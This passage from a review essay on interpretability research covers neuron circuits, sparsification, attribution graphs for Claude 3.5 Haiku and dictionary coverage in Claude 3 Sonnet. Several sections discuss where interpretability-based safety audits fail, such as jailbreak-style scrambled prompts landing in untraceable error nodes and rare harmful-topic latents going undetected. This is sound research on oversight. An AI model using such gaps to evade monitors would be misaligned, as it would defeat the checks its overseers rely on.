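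### What the recurring units do

The few neurons that recur can still be very important. When Li and Subramani ablated the consensus neurons for addition in Gemma, the model lost all of its accuracy on that task. Across all models and tasks, ablating the consensus neurons removed about half of the original accuracy, beyond what ablating the same number of random neurons removed. They did not run the reverse test of keeping only the consensus neurons, so it is unknown how much of the task those neurons could do alone.

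The consensus neurons were also fairly specific to their task. On average, ablating a task's own neurons lowered its accuracy by 29.4 percentage points more than ablating another task's neurons did. For heads and MLP blocks, the difference was only 0.7 points. The blocks recur because every task needs them, so identifying them does little to explain how the model does any particular task.

Results for sparse autoencoder latents were much like those for neurons. Li and Subramani repeated the Gemma experiment with public dictionaries of about 16,000 latents per layer. The average consensus circuit had 226 latents, compared with 2,242 neurons, and ablating it did about as much damage, with about the same specificity. Part of this tenfold reduction arose because they ranked only latents whose activity differed between the clean and the corrupted prompt, so the top 10% contained about 1,070 to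 3,110 latents, compared with 23,960 neurons. Reuse was still only 17.3% on average, and most of the improvement over neurons came from the addition task. On the three tasks where they tried dictionaries four times as large, reuse did not improve.

In the indirect object identification task, 256 latents appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits, but ablating all of them left Gemma's accuracy at 100%. Explaining these recurring latents would therefore explain nothing that the model needed to get the answer right. Ablating each prompt's own top 10% of latents instead lowered the log-probability of the right name by between 12 and 20, which makes that name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring latents encode the sentence's template, while the latents that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. The comparison isn't quite even, because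 each prompt's own list is at least four times as long as the recurring list.

### More than one list for the same prompt

Even for a single prompt, the units identified as important depend on the attribution method. Li and Subramani repeated their EAP-IG analysis with RelP, the method that Arora and colleagues used for neurons. Heads and blocks were still reused far more than neurons, with a median reuse of 78.4% compared with 4.5%. But the two methods produced largely different circuits for the same task. Their overlap, the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in either, was 0.23 for heads and blocks and 0.16 for neurons. For heads and blocks, changing the method altered the circuits more than changing the task did, since EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

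Some of this disagreement may arise because several sets of neurons can have the same effect. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied questions that need two steps, such as one about *The Lion King* where the first step gives "Simba" and the second gives the answer, "Scar". For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set them to the values they take on a simpler question that needs only the first step, such as who the film's main character is. In three small models, this made the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", more likely than the correct answer on 28 of 32 questions.

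Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. Between one and eight neurons were enough to change the preference, and in 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the model depends on one of these subsets alone, even if that subset's effect is described correctly. The groups also worked when the question was rephrased, but they had much weaker effects on other two-step questions.

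A neuron can also turn up as important on every prompt because it carries nothing specific to any of them. In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 neurons to zero lowered a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, and the effect carried over to new questions. But replacing the neurons' values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the values were nearly constant. Zeroing the neurons had removed a steady background signal, and there was no evidence that it removed information about any particular capital. Li and Subramani's results pass a similar check, since replacing values with their averages gave nearly the same results as setting them to zero.

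### Searching for groups that do recur

Li and Subramani sorted prompts by human-defined tasks, which may not match how a model divides up its work. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) derived the groups from data instead. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million passages of educational web text, Wikipedia and mathematics. For each passage, they recorded the five neurons in each layer with the largest attributions for the next token, then looked for neurons that appeared together more often than expected by chance.

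Only 17 neurons were on this list for more than a fifth of the passages. The list has 150 places, five in each of 30 layers, so these 17 can fill at most 11% of them. Almost all the other neurons that mattered for a prediction did so on a minority of passages.

The search produced thousands of candidate groups, which Shilov and colleagues call communities. One has six neurons in six layers and makes words that start with a vowel more likely after "an". The researchers tested it by ablating neurons and measuring how far the next-token probabilities shifted, using the KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. Ablating the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Those layers have 86,016 neurons in all, but keeping only the six and the four of the 17 common neurons that are in the same layers gave 0.053. So within those layers, a short list covers this behavior on prompts sampled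 independently of the search.

The six neurons are also redundant with one another. When the other neurons in those layers had already been ablated, removing any one of the six barely changed the predictions, but removing all six made them drastically worse.

Shilov and colleagues then tested their communities on new passages. They counted a passage as explained if one community of at most 128 neurons was both necessary and sufficient for the contribution of at least one layer. By this lenient standard, the communities explained 10.3% of passages, while groups with shuffled members explained 3%. Coverage fell to 3.3% when one community had to account for at least twelve layers.

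Coverage was very uneven across communities. At one setting of the search, the ten most useful communities covered about 1.5% of passages, which is at least a quarter of what any single setting achieved. Grammar accounted for 2.9% of the communities but 15.3% of the passages explained, while completing common phrases accounted for 42.3% of the communities but 31.3% of the passages. A few general-purpose communities each cover many passages, and many others each handle a phrase such as "each other" or "made up".

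The remaining 90% of passages may depend on groups that this search could not find. It examined only the last token of each passage, assigned each neuron to one group at each setting, and gave different results when run on different text. Shilov and colleagues do not treat the 10.3% found by this method as an upper limit. But nobody has yet shown that a manageable set of reusable groups covers most of what a language model does.

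### Ablating 92% of a model's neuron activations

Another Goodfire study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026) by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of certain neuron activations on each forward pass, or run of the model, raised the loss by only 2.9%. The weakest activations can belong to different neurons on each pass, so this result doesn't show that 92.2% of the neurons are unimportant and that only the other 7.8% need explaining.

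The set of ablated neurons changes with every token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model: each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. The chosen experts in a layer have 4,096 neurons in total. For each token, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 with the strongest activations in each layer and set the rest to zero, then ranked the neurons again for the next token and kept a different 320. Since 13 × 320 is more than 4,096, 13 tokens sent to the same experts could together need every neuron in them. Removing the same 92.2% of neurons permanently would be a far harsher test, and the 2.9% figure doesn't show how the model would do on it.

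The 7.8% also leaves out one expert in each layer. This expert processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it intact, as inneratom-ai (2026) pointed out in a follow-up, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. With that expert's neurons included, the model kept about 18% of the neurons active on each token. Ranking all the neurons together reduced this to 12% for the same rise in loss.

The same follow-up applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In all four families of models without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number of them. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement. Much of the difference arises because choosing between "is" and "are" in one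 kind of sentence is a much smaller task than keeping predictions intact on general text. The number matters more than the share for anyone who hopes to read through everything a model uses on a given token.

### How well a short description fits a neuron

Having many neurons to explain across prompts would be less of a problem if each were easy to explain. Tigges and colleagues make a good case that many are. They traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped its firings into "modes", each corresponding to one role in the model's computation. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's causal effect. Cammarata's broader companion essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the outlook for interpretability is far better than many researchers had feared.

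AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron, and Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also estimate the neuron's activation on each token when the neuron was strongly active. Replacing the ablated neuron's activations with these estimates repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Agents also used the descriptions to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in ten billion tokens of ordinary text, which is hard to do with a description that only fits past examples.

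These scores are strongest for frequent, strong firings. Suppose a neuron fires on one passage in 10,000, and the judge wrongly expects it to fire on 5% of the others. In 10,000 passages, the judge would raise about 500 false alarms for one real firing. The description would still help readers understand the neuron, but it would not help them find the rare passages where it matters.

Rare modes are even harder to detect. One neuron in the study responds to Colorado and has a rare second mode for "Tornado". If the second mode accounted for one firing in a thousand, the description "Colorado" would be right 99.9% of the time, and someone who checked a hundred examples would probably miss the error. This error is harmless, but a rare second mode could also involve something a safety team needs to know about.

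Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar conclusion about how readable neurons are by looking at what a neuron adds to the output instead of what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, so it does the same thing for inputs that seem unrelated. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. But they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, so explaining a fact can take a long list of neurons even when each one makes sense.

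### What a small rise in average loss can conceal

A 2.9% increase in the loss is small on average, but the damage may be very uneven across tokens. If the model's loss is 2 per token, the increase is 0.058. Spread evenly, this would make each correct token about 6% less likely. If all of it fell on one token in a hundred, the loss on those tokens would rise by 5.8, making the correct token about 330 times less likely.

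An ability that the model uses on one token in a million could disappear without visibly changing the average, like the rare latent in the earlier worked example. So could a harmful behavior that depends on weak activations. Researchers could discard everything that produces that behavior and still report that the remaining 7.8% accounts for nearly all of the model's performance.

Reasoning in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, needed separate attention. Tigges and colleagues restored it in the sparsified model with what they call double-negative activations. A neuron in this model multiplies two numbers, and the term presumably refers to cases where both are negative. The first number has passed through a function that never goes far below zero, so the product tends to be small. A rule that keeps the strongest activations would tend to discard it, even though weak activations can be useful.

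### Which texts the researchers tested

A few days after the study appeared, testingthewaters (2026) praised the work in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, but raised a broader objection by asking which prompts and documents the results came from. Researchers took up mechanistic interpretability partly because large models keep showing behavior that nobody expected. An explanation that works on familiar text is of limited use for anticipating such behavior unless it can also predict what the model does in situations nobody has examined.

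The post suggests five kinds of text to try:

- new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself
- random strings of words
- odd tokens that are known to make models misbehave
- system prompts and other documents that receive special emphasis in training
- jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards

The objection doesn't show that the results fail on any of these, but it fits what other researchers have found. Shilov and colleagues found different communities when they used different text, and the dictionaries in Sharkey and colleagues' review mostly lacked good latents for refusal until their training data included chat conversations. Researchers will also miss a neuron's rare second mode, however carefully they describe the first, unless the test set contains text that triggers it.

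No one, including Goodfire, has commented on the post. The follow-up by inneratom-ai mainly varied the models, though it also tried longer texts. Someone could answer the objection directly by repeating the ablation on each of the five kinds of text and reporting each rise in loss separately. If jailbreaks needed 40% of the neurons and encyclopedia articles needed 8%, an average over mostly ordinary text would hide the difference.

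## Claude 3.5 Haiku: what attribution graphs leave out

In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing a single prediction through a model and marking where the trace stops. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method and tests it mainly on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

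### Replacing the MLPs

A sparse autoencoder helps show what a model represents at one place in the network, but not how the model computed it. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder produces its output as a sum of a few active latents, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so researchers can use it in place of the MLP.

Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads from one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

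aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖ xₖ)

ŷₘ = D₁→ₘ a₁ + D₂→ₘ a₂ + … + Dₘ→ₘ aₘ

Here xₖ is the model's running total of activations at layer k, Eₖ holds the encoder weights, and aₖ lists the resulting latent activations. JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. ŷₘ is the predicted MLP output at layer m, the sum of contributions from the latents of layers 1 to m. Each D holds the weights from one layer's latents to one layer's output. As with a sparse autoencoder, training balances accuracy against the number of active latents.

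A cross-layer transcoder makes the explanation shorter because its latents can write to many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a path of seven Copenhagen latents, while the cross-layer version needed only latents in layer 1. But if the original model builds up "Copenhagen" over many layers, the shorter explanation misdescribes it.

The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million latents, an average of 235 active per token and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. The largest one for the 18-layer model had 10 million latents, 88 active per token and an error of about 11.5%.

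A replacement model is the original model with every MLP output swapped for the transcoder's prediction. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's about 50% of the time. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match is probably higher on ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict. The mismatches occur partly because errors in early layers compound in later ones.

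### The graph for one prompt

To study one prompt, the researchers build a local replacement model. They add back whatever the transcoder missed at each layer and token. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the factors that rescale activations between layers, at their values in the original model. The result gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This match is guaranteed, so it can't be used to judge how good the latents are. Even a transcoder that predicted nothing would match, because the added-back errors would supply everything it missed.

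With these parts fixed, the direct effect of one latent on another is the source latent's activation multiplied by a weight, and a latent's total input is the sum of these effects. An attribution graph shows these effects as edges. Its nodes are the active latents at each token, the prompt tokens, the candidate output tokens, and error nodes, which represent what the transcoder missed. Error nodes have no incoming edges and no interpretation, so a trace that reaches one stops there.

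Ameisen and colleagues measure each node's influence on the output in three steps. They take the absolute value of every edge, scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1, and add up the paths of every length:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

A is the table of scaled edges and I is the identity matrix. A² covers two-step paths, A³ covers three-step paths, and so on. Suppose the output gets 60% of its input from latent F and 40% from an error node, while F gets half of its input from a token in the prompt and half from another error node. F has an influence of 0.6 on the output, and the token has an influence of 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3.

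Two scores summarize how much of the graph avoids error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens entirely through latents, which is 0.3 in this example. The completeness score gives partial credit by averaging the share of each node's input that comes from latents or tokens, weighting each node by its influence and the output by 1. In this example, it is (1 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5) / 1.6, or 0.56.

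For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the graph had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With separate transcoders for each layer, completeness was almost the same (0.78), but the replacement score was only 0.37. Path length probably explains much of the difference in replacement score. If 80% of the input at every step came from latents or tokens, a two-step path would keep 64% and a four-step path 41%. Long chains of reasoning will therefore probably be harder to trace than short ones, even with an equally good transcoder.

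Neither score measures how much of the behavior people understand. Both count a latent as explained even if nobody knows what it means, and both take the attention patterns as given. Using absolute values also distorts each source's share of the influence. If a latent receives +10 from one source and −9 from another, the sources get 53% and 47% of the influence, although their effects nearly cancel.

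Ameisen and colleagues therefore compared influence with the effects of real ablations on 20 prompts. One latent's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first on the second's activation. This is good agreement for single links, but agreement was worse for long chains. When the researchers perturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way, the two responded similarly one layer later but diverged over the following layers.

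### How much pruning removes

A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the researchers prune it. They rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones that together account for 80% of the total. They then keep the edges that account for 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

Keeping 80% of the influence does not mean keeping 80% of the behavior. Influence counts the same path once for every node on it, so the total can be more than 1. In the small example above, the influence of the four nodes that feed the output adds up to 1.6. Ameisen and colleagues say that they chose the thresholds by hand to keep the graphs readable, and that the thresholds correspond only very roughly to a share of the output explained.

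The completeness score gives a better idea of the cost if pruned nodes count as errors. Ameisen and colleagues report it for a prompt in which the 18-layer model has to finish the acronym of the "International Advanced Security Group":

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |

Going from 27 nodes to 55 raises completeness by 0.12. The next 82 nodes add 0.13, and another 99 add 0.04. So importance is heavy-tailed even within a single prediction about a made-up acronym, with a few dozen nodes covering more than half.

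### From thousands of nodes to one diagram

Rhyme planning is the best-known result of the method. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Its second line ended with "rabbit", and the researchers wanted to know whether the model had chosen that word in advance.

The text up to "rabbit" is about 25 tokens long. At 235 active latents per token, the full graph would have roughly 6,000 latent nodes, and a tenfold reduction would leave about 600. For their published graphs, Lindsey and colleagues also tagged nodes that interested them to protect those nodes from pruning. They then grouped related nodes by hand into "supernodes" and drew a diagram of how the main supernodes affect one another.

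In the diagram, latents for the sound at the end of "grab it" activate latents for "rabbit" and "habit" on the line break. These latents promote "rabbit" at the end of the second line and help choose earlier words in that line, such as "like", which sets up a comparison with a rabbit.

The full graph accounts for the whole output, but only because it includes the error nodes. The pruned graph keeps about 80% of the influence. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much their final diagrams cover. These diagrams leave out parts that are necessary but "boring", such as latents that indicate that a prompt is about math. That is reasonable for showing an interesting mechanism, but it means most people see the version whose coverage is unknown. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has since defined completeness and replacement scores that count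 only grouped latents, which would provide the missing measurement.

Interventions on Haiku itself show that the planning latents affect which word ends a line. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" latents and activated one for "green" at each token position in turn. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. In 25 other poems, activating a chosen word's latent made the line end with that word 70% of the time.

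Setting a group of latents to zero is often not enough to change the output. To get a clear effect, the researchers frequently had to push the latents to a negative multiple of their original value. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because their latents capture only part of the mechanism. Self-repair could also contribute. So the latents in the diagram can steer the behavior even when they are only part of what produces it.

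Lindsey and colleagues found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude 3.5 Haiku may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack latents for some of the planned words, and the attribution graph doesn't show which.

Attempts to repeat the result in open models face the same ambiguity. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports an independent verification in small models, but only transcoder latents revealed planning, while six standard steering methods did not. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) split the original result into three claims and confirmed one. It did not recover the two that make the result evidence of planning, including the claim that latents for the planned word are active before the line begins. The study rightly does not call this a refutation, because a plan would look the same as no plan if the open transcoders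 had no latent for it.

### Where the method gives no satisfying account

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, so the success rate on ordinary conversations could be quite different. They say that even in the successful cases, the published findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

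One major cause of failure is that the graphs take attention patterns as given. They show what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model moved it. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The graph traces Haiku's prediction of "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but leaves out that the model attended to that word because it came after "Aunt". Similarly, when Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended with B, 1945, the graph shows that it copied the letter B from the correct option but not how it recognized that option as correct.

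*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* supplies some of the missing detail for rhymes. It identifies a set of attention heads, chiefly one in layer 21, that carry the plan forward from the line break. Finding these heads required a separate investigation because they do not appear in an attribution graph.

The graphs also omit inactive latents, and sometimes a behavior depends on a latent being off. Haiku has latents for being unable to answer a question, which are on by default, and latents for familiar names switch them off. Explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan therefore requires latents that do not appear in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues found them by comparing Jordan with an invented person, "Michael Batkin". That works if the researcher can guess which comparison to make, but there are tens of millions of inactive latents to choose from. A model's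 failure to refuse a dangerous request might present the same problem, because the explanation could be that a refusal latent stayed off.

Long prompts are difficult to graph because every token adds nodes. One solution is to discard the weakest nodes before building the whole graph. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces only the 7,500 most influential latent nodes, partly to save memory and partly because the others are unlikely to be important. The omitted nodes could still matter when taken together.

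*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) uses latents that each describe a whole turn of a conversation instead of one token. On 300 conversations of two to six turns, a design combining both kinds of latent had the highest completeness and replacement scores. It reconstructed the activations slightly worse than single-token latents did, so better reconstruction doesn't always mean better coverage. Both scores rose as the conversations got longer, which is encouraging for long prompts.

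Each graph also explains only one output token, while a model's answer may have hundreds. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens from a model's written reasoning and combines the results into one graph per sentence. This covers more of the answer, but it can also miss something important in the tokens that aren't selected.

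### The work of reading the graphs

Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, an experienced reader can usually get the overall picture from a graph in one to two hours. Checking it can take longer, they say. At that rate, reading the graphs for a thousand prompts would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours, before any checking.

Explaining one prompt also helps less with explaining the next than the diagrams suggest. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and drew much the same diagram each time. Of the 27 latents in the groups shared between languages, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three pruned graphs. The groups recur more reliably than the individual latents in them. Li and Subramani similarly found that a task's important neurons change from prompt to prompt.

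Language models can help interpret attribution graphs. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the labeling of individual latents. *ADAG* (2026) automates the grouping as well, and its test cases include the Dallas question that Arora and colleagues traced. It sorts the units into 64 groups and describes what activates each group and what the group promotes. Automation makes it practical to read many more graphs, but it can't recover what they leave out.

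### Error nodes and unusual prompts

Error nodes can hide the whole explanation, especially on text unlike the transcoder's training data. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing software in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitalization. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal's cause. Jailbreaks often use unusual wording like this, so the method is weakest on some of the prompts that matter most for safety.

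Lindsey and colleagues think a safety audit using their method might catch a problem by luck, but would be quite likely to miss the computation that mattered. An audit that finds nothing should therefore make people only slightly more confident that the model is safe.

Newer transcoders leave less to the error nodes, at least in small models. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. The "telephone" graph scored well below that, at 0.61 and 0.80, but the models and prompts are different, so better transcoders may not account for the whole gain. The paper's example prompt asks for the opposite of "large", which is much easier to trace than a scrambled request for malware.

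## Claude 3 Sonnet: which concepts a dictionary finds

An attribution graph can show a concept directly only if the dictionary used to build it has a latent for that concept. Templeton and colleagues studied which concepts get a latent. They trained three dictionaries on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and counted a latent as dead if it never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

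| Dictionary | Latents | Dead | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

Some of the "dead" latents may be rare rather than inactive, since a sample of ten million tokens will usually miss a latent that fires once in 100 million tokens.

### Searching for a concept

To look for a concept, the researchers gave the model a short prompt that ended with it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that were most active on the last token. Claude then wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any explanation singled out the concept, or part of it, as the main thing the latent detects. The explanation "Mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" did not qualify, but replacing "such as" with "especially" was just enough.

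This search can miss a latent that ranks sixth or one that Claude explains badly, so its counts are probably somewhat low, but the gaps were still large. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, yet even in the largest dictionary, the search found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

How often a concept appears in the training text may help determine whether the dictionary has a latent for it. Chemical elements that came up often almost always had one, while those that came up rarely or never did not.

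### The frequency threshold

Templeton and colleagues then measured this relationship for elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They chose concepts with unambiguous one-word names and counted how often each name appeared in text like the dictionaries' training data. The count was crude, since the total for the metal lead also included uses of the verb "lead".

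The same rule held for all three dictionaries. A concept became more likely than not to have its own latent at a frequency slightly below

1 / (number of live latents)

When the researchers rescaled each dictionary's results by its number of live latents, the three curves nearly overlapped. The threshold was also similar in all four categories.

Suppose the name of a borough appears once in five million tokens. It is five times too rare for the 1M dictionary, whose threshold is about one in a million, and nearly twice too rare for the 4M dictionary. The 34M dictionary, whose threshold is about one in 12 million, will probably have a latent for it. A side street's name that appears once in a billion tokens is about 80 times too rare for the 34M dictionary. A dictionary would need roughly a billion live latents to include it, or nearly three billion in total if 65% were still dead.

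It isn't clear whether the frequency threshold for a concept to get a latent depends on the dictionary's training data or on Claude's. The two datasets are very similar, so a rare concept could lack a latent because it seldom appeared in the dictionary's data or because Claude represents it only weakly.

The rule also seems to indicate how heavy the tail of features is. In the simplest version of the model that Michaud and colleagues use, a dictionary gives one latent to each feature, starting with the most common, so a dictionary with N latents stops at the N-th most common feature. If the threshold is proportional to 1/N, so is the frequency of the N-th feature. This is Zipf's law, which Templeton and colleagues tentatively suggest as an explanation. It would put α near zero, where the tail is heaviest.

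But the same model allows another explanation. Some features may have several dimensions, such as a value that moves around a circle, and a dictionary can keep lowering its training loss by using a separate latent for each small arc. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a single feature of this kind took up most of a dictionary's 100 million latents, and the dictionary found only 3 million features.

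Suppose the loss on such a feature is proportional to 1/n^β when it gets n latents. If β is smaller than α, their equations imply a threshold proportional to 1/N^(1+β). When β is near zero, this is again close to 1/N, whatever α is. The frequency rule therefore can't establish how heavy the tail is.

Some evidence counts against this second explanation. When the simulated features also varied in strength, as real ones seem to, extra latents stopped helping after about two per dimension. Michaud and colleagues leave open which case applies to real models.

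### Concepts without a latent of their own

A concept that lacks its own latent may still be present in the reconstructed activations. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could represent with one latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State. A thousand latents for places and a thousand for kinds of things could distinguish up to a million pairs, so combinations of existing latents may represent the boroughs that lack their own.

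Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, offer partial support from image models. They compared latents with labels people had given to pictures, such as the pattern on a bird's belly, and found that small groups of latents matched the labels better than the best single latent did. But they counted a concept as present if any latent in its group fired, whereas the New York example needs both latents to fire together. Their result shows that one concept can be spread over several latents, but it doesn't test whether combinations of general latents can pick out a rare concept.

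If such combinations are common, people have far fewer features to explain than the model has concepts. But they would still need to know which combinations matter, and a monitor that watched one latent at a time would miss them.

### Olah's "dark matter"

Chris Olah of Anthropic thinks the dictionaries are missing a great many features. In the July 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's collection of informal research notes, Olah noted that the largest dictionary had latents for some of San Francisco's neighborhoods. But Claude could answer questions about small coffee shops in the city and about which streets intersect. Each neighborhood presumably has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, each much rarer. If the same ratio held across the whole dictionary, there would be more than a billion features.

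People are a similar example. Claude could identify Olah, but the dictionary was far from having a latent for him. The model may also have memorization features, which would help it reproduce particular pieces of text and could be extremely rare and very numerous.

Olah compares these features to dark matter, in the original sense of matter that astronomers cannot observe directly but whose influence they can. A dictionary is like a telescope that shows the brightest stars first, and a better one shows fainter stars. But without a major advance, features below some frequency may stay out of reach. (Other researchers use "dark matter" for the part of the activations that a dictionary fails to reconstruct, which need not consist of rare features.)

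The San Francisco estimate counts facts that Claude knows and assumes that each fact needs its own feature. If Claude represents a coffee shop as a combination of a neighborhood, a type of business and a few fragments of a name, the true number of features could be much smaller. Olah presents the estimate as a suggestion, and so far nobody has a way to count the features directly.

### Are rare features less important?

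Olah adds that these rare features may be the vast majority, "although less important, since they're uncommon". For individual features, this follows from the formula for average importance, because if two features have the same effect when active, the rarer one has the lower average.

Taken together, the rare features could still matter a great deal. Suppose that a dictionary has found the 12 million most common features, that the model has 1.2 billion, and that all of them have the same effect when active. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^s, the share of total importance that the dictionary misses depends on the exponent s:

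| Exponent s | Importance outside the first 12 million features |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2% |
| 1.0 | 21% |
| 0.74 | 70% |
| 0.57 | 86% |

All four exponents come from real dictionaries. The first two are the ends of the range that Peter and Søgaard measured. Michaud and colleagues measured the other two in public dictionaries for Gemma 2 models, using the latents ranked between 100 and 10,000. (They take these slopes to mean that α is about 0.5 to 0.7, but by their own formula an exponent below 1 makes α negative.)

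So Olah's remark could be right or badly wrong about the rare features as a group. The table extrapolates from measurements on small dictionaries to more than a billion features, and the result depends heavily on the exponent. The faster fall that Peter and Søgaard found at the end of the ranking would shrink the missing share.

Rare features may also have unusually large or harmful effects when they are active. In one such case, Anthropic researchers looked for latents specific to biological weapons but found few, even in the 34M dictionary (*Circuits Updates*, September 2024). The most relevant latents covered broader subjects, such as materials for making bombs or illegal drugs.

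The researchers then added synthetic text about biological weapons to the dictionary's training data. Afterwards, the latent most important for predicting whether a prompt was harmful was one that responded to discussions of modifying pathogens. Claude had not changed, so it must already have represented this information. At least for this topic, the original dictionary had missed it because of its training data.

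The experiment shows why frequency is a poor guide to which concepts a safety team needs to find. Biological weapons make up very little of ordinary text, so a latent for them would rank low on average importance even if it determined whether Claude gave dangerous help. The experiment tested how well the new latents predict harmful prompts, so it doesn't show how much they influence Claude's answers.

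### The cost of a complete dictionary

Templeton and colleagues think it quite likely that they are orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, even in the one layer they studied. They also think finding every feature in every layer would take much more computation than training Claude did, so they conclude the field needs far more efficient methods.

The computation needed to train a dictionary rises so quickly because it is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training tokens. If each concept has to appear some fixed number of times in the training data for a dictionary to learn it, the number of tokens must also grow in proportion to the number of latents. The computation then grows with the square of the dictionary's size. Going from 12 million live latents to a billion, about 83 times as many, would take nearly 7,000 times as much computation.

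Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, found that the amount of data a dictionary needs grows roughly in proportion to its number of latents, at least for small dictionaries. They trained dictionaries on Llama 3.1 8B and varied the number of different activation vectors in the training data. At the largest training budget, a dictionary with 16,000 latents stopped improving noticeably at 20 to 40 million vectors, and one with 128,000 latents at 160 to 320 million. Both ranges equal 1,250 to 2,500 vectors per latent.

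At that rate, a billion latents would need at least 1.25 trillion vectors, which would fill about 10 petabytes. The dictionary would have about 8 trillion weights, a thousand times as many as Llama 3.1 8B, and would cover only one layer. This is a long extrapolation from 128,000 latents, but it is consistent with the view that a complete dictionary would take more compute to train than the model.

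The same study also found that researchers can store a smaller set of activations and train on it several times, instead of collecting new ones throughout training. This cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64 with almost no loss in quality, though the dictionary still had to process the same total number of vectors.

Reusing data doesn't help with concepts that the stored set lacks. If a feature appears on a share p of tokens, and the tokens are independent, the chance that it is missing from a set of U tokens is

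(1 − p)^U

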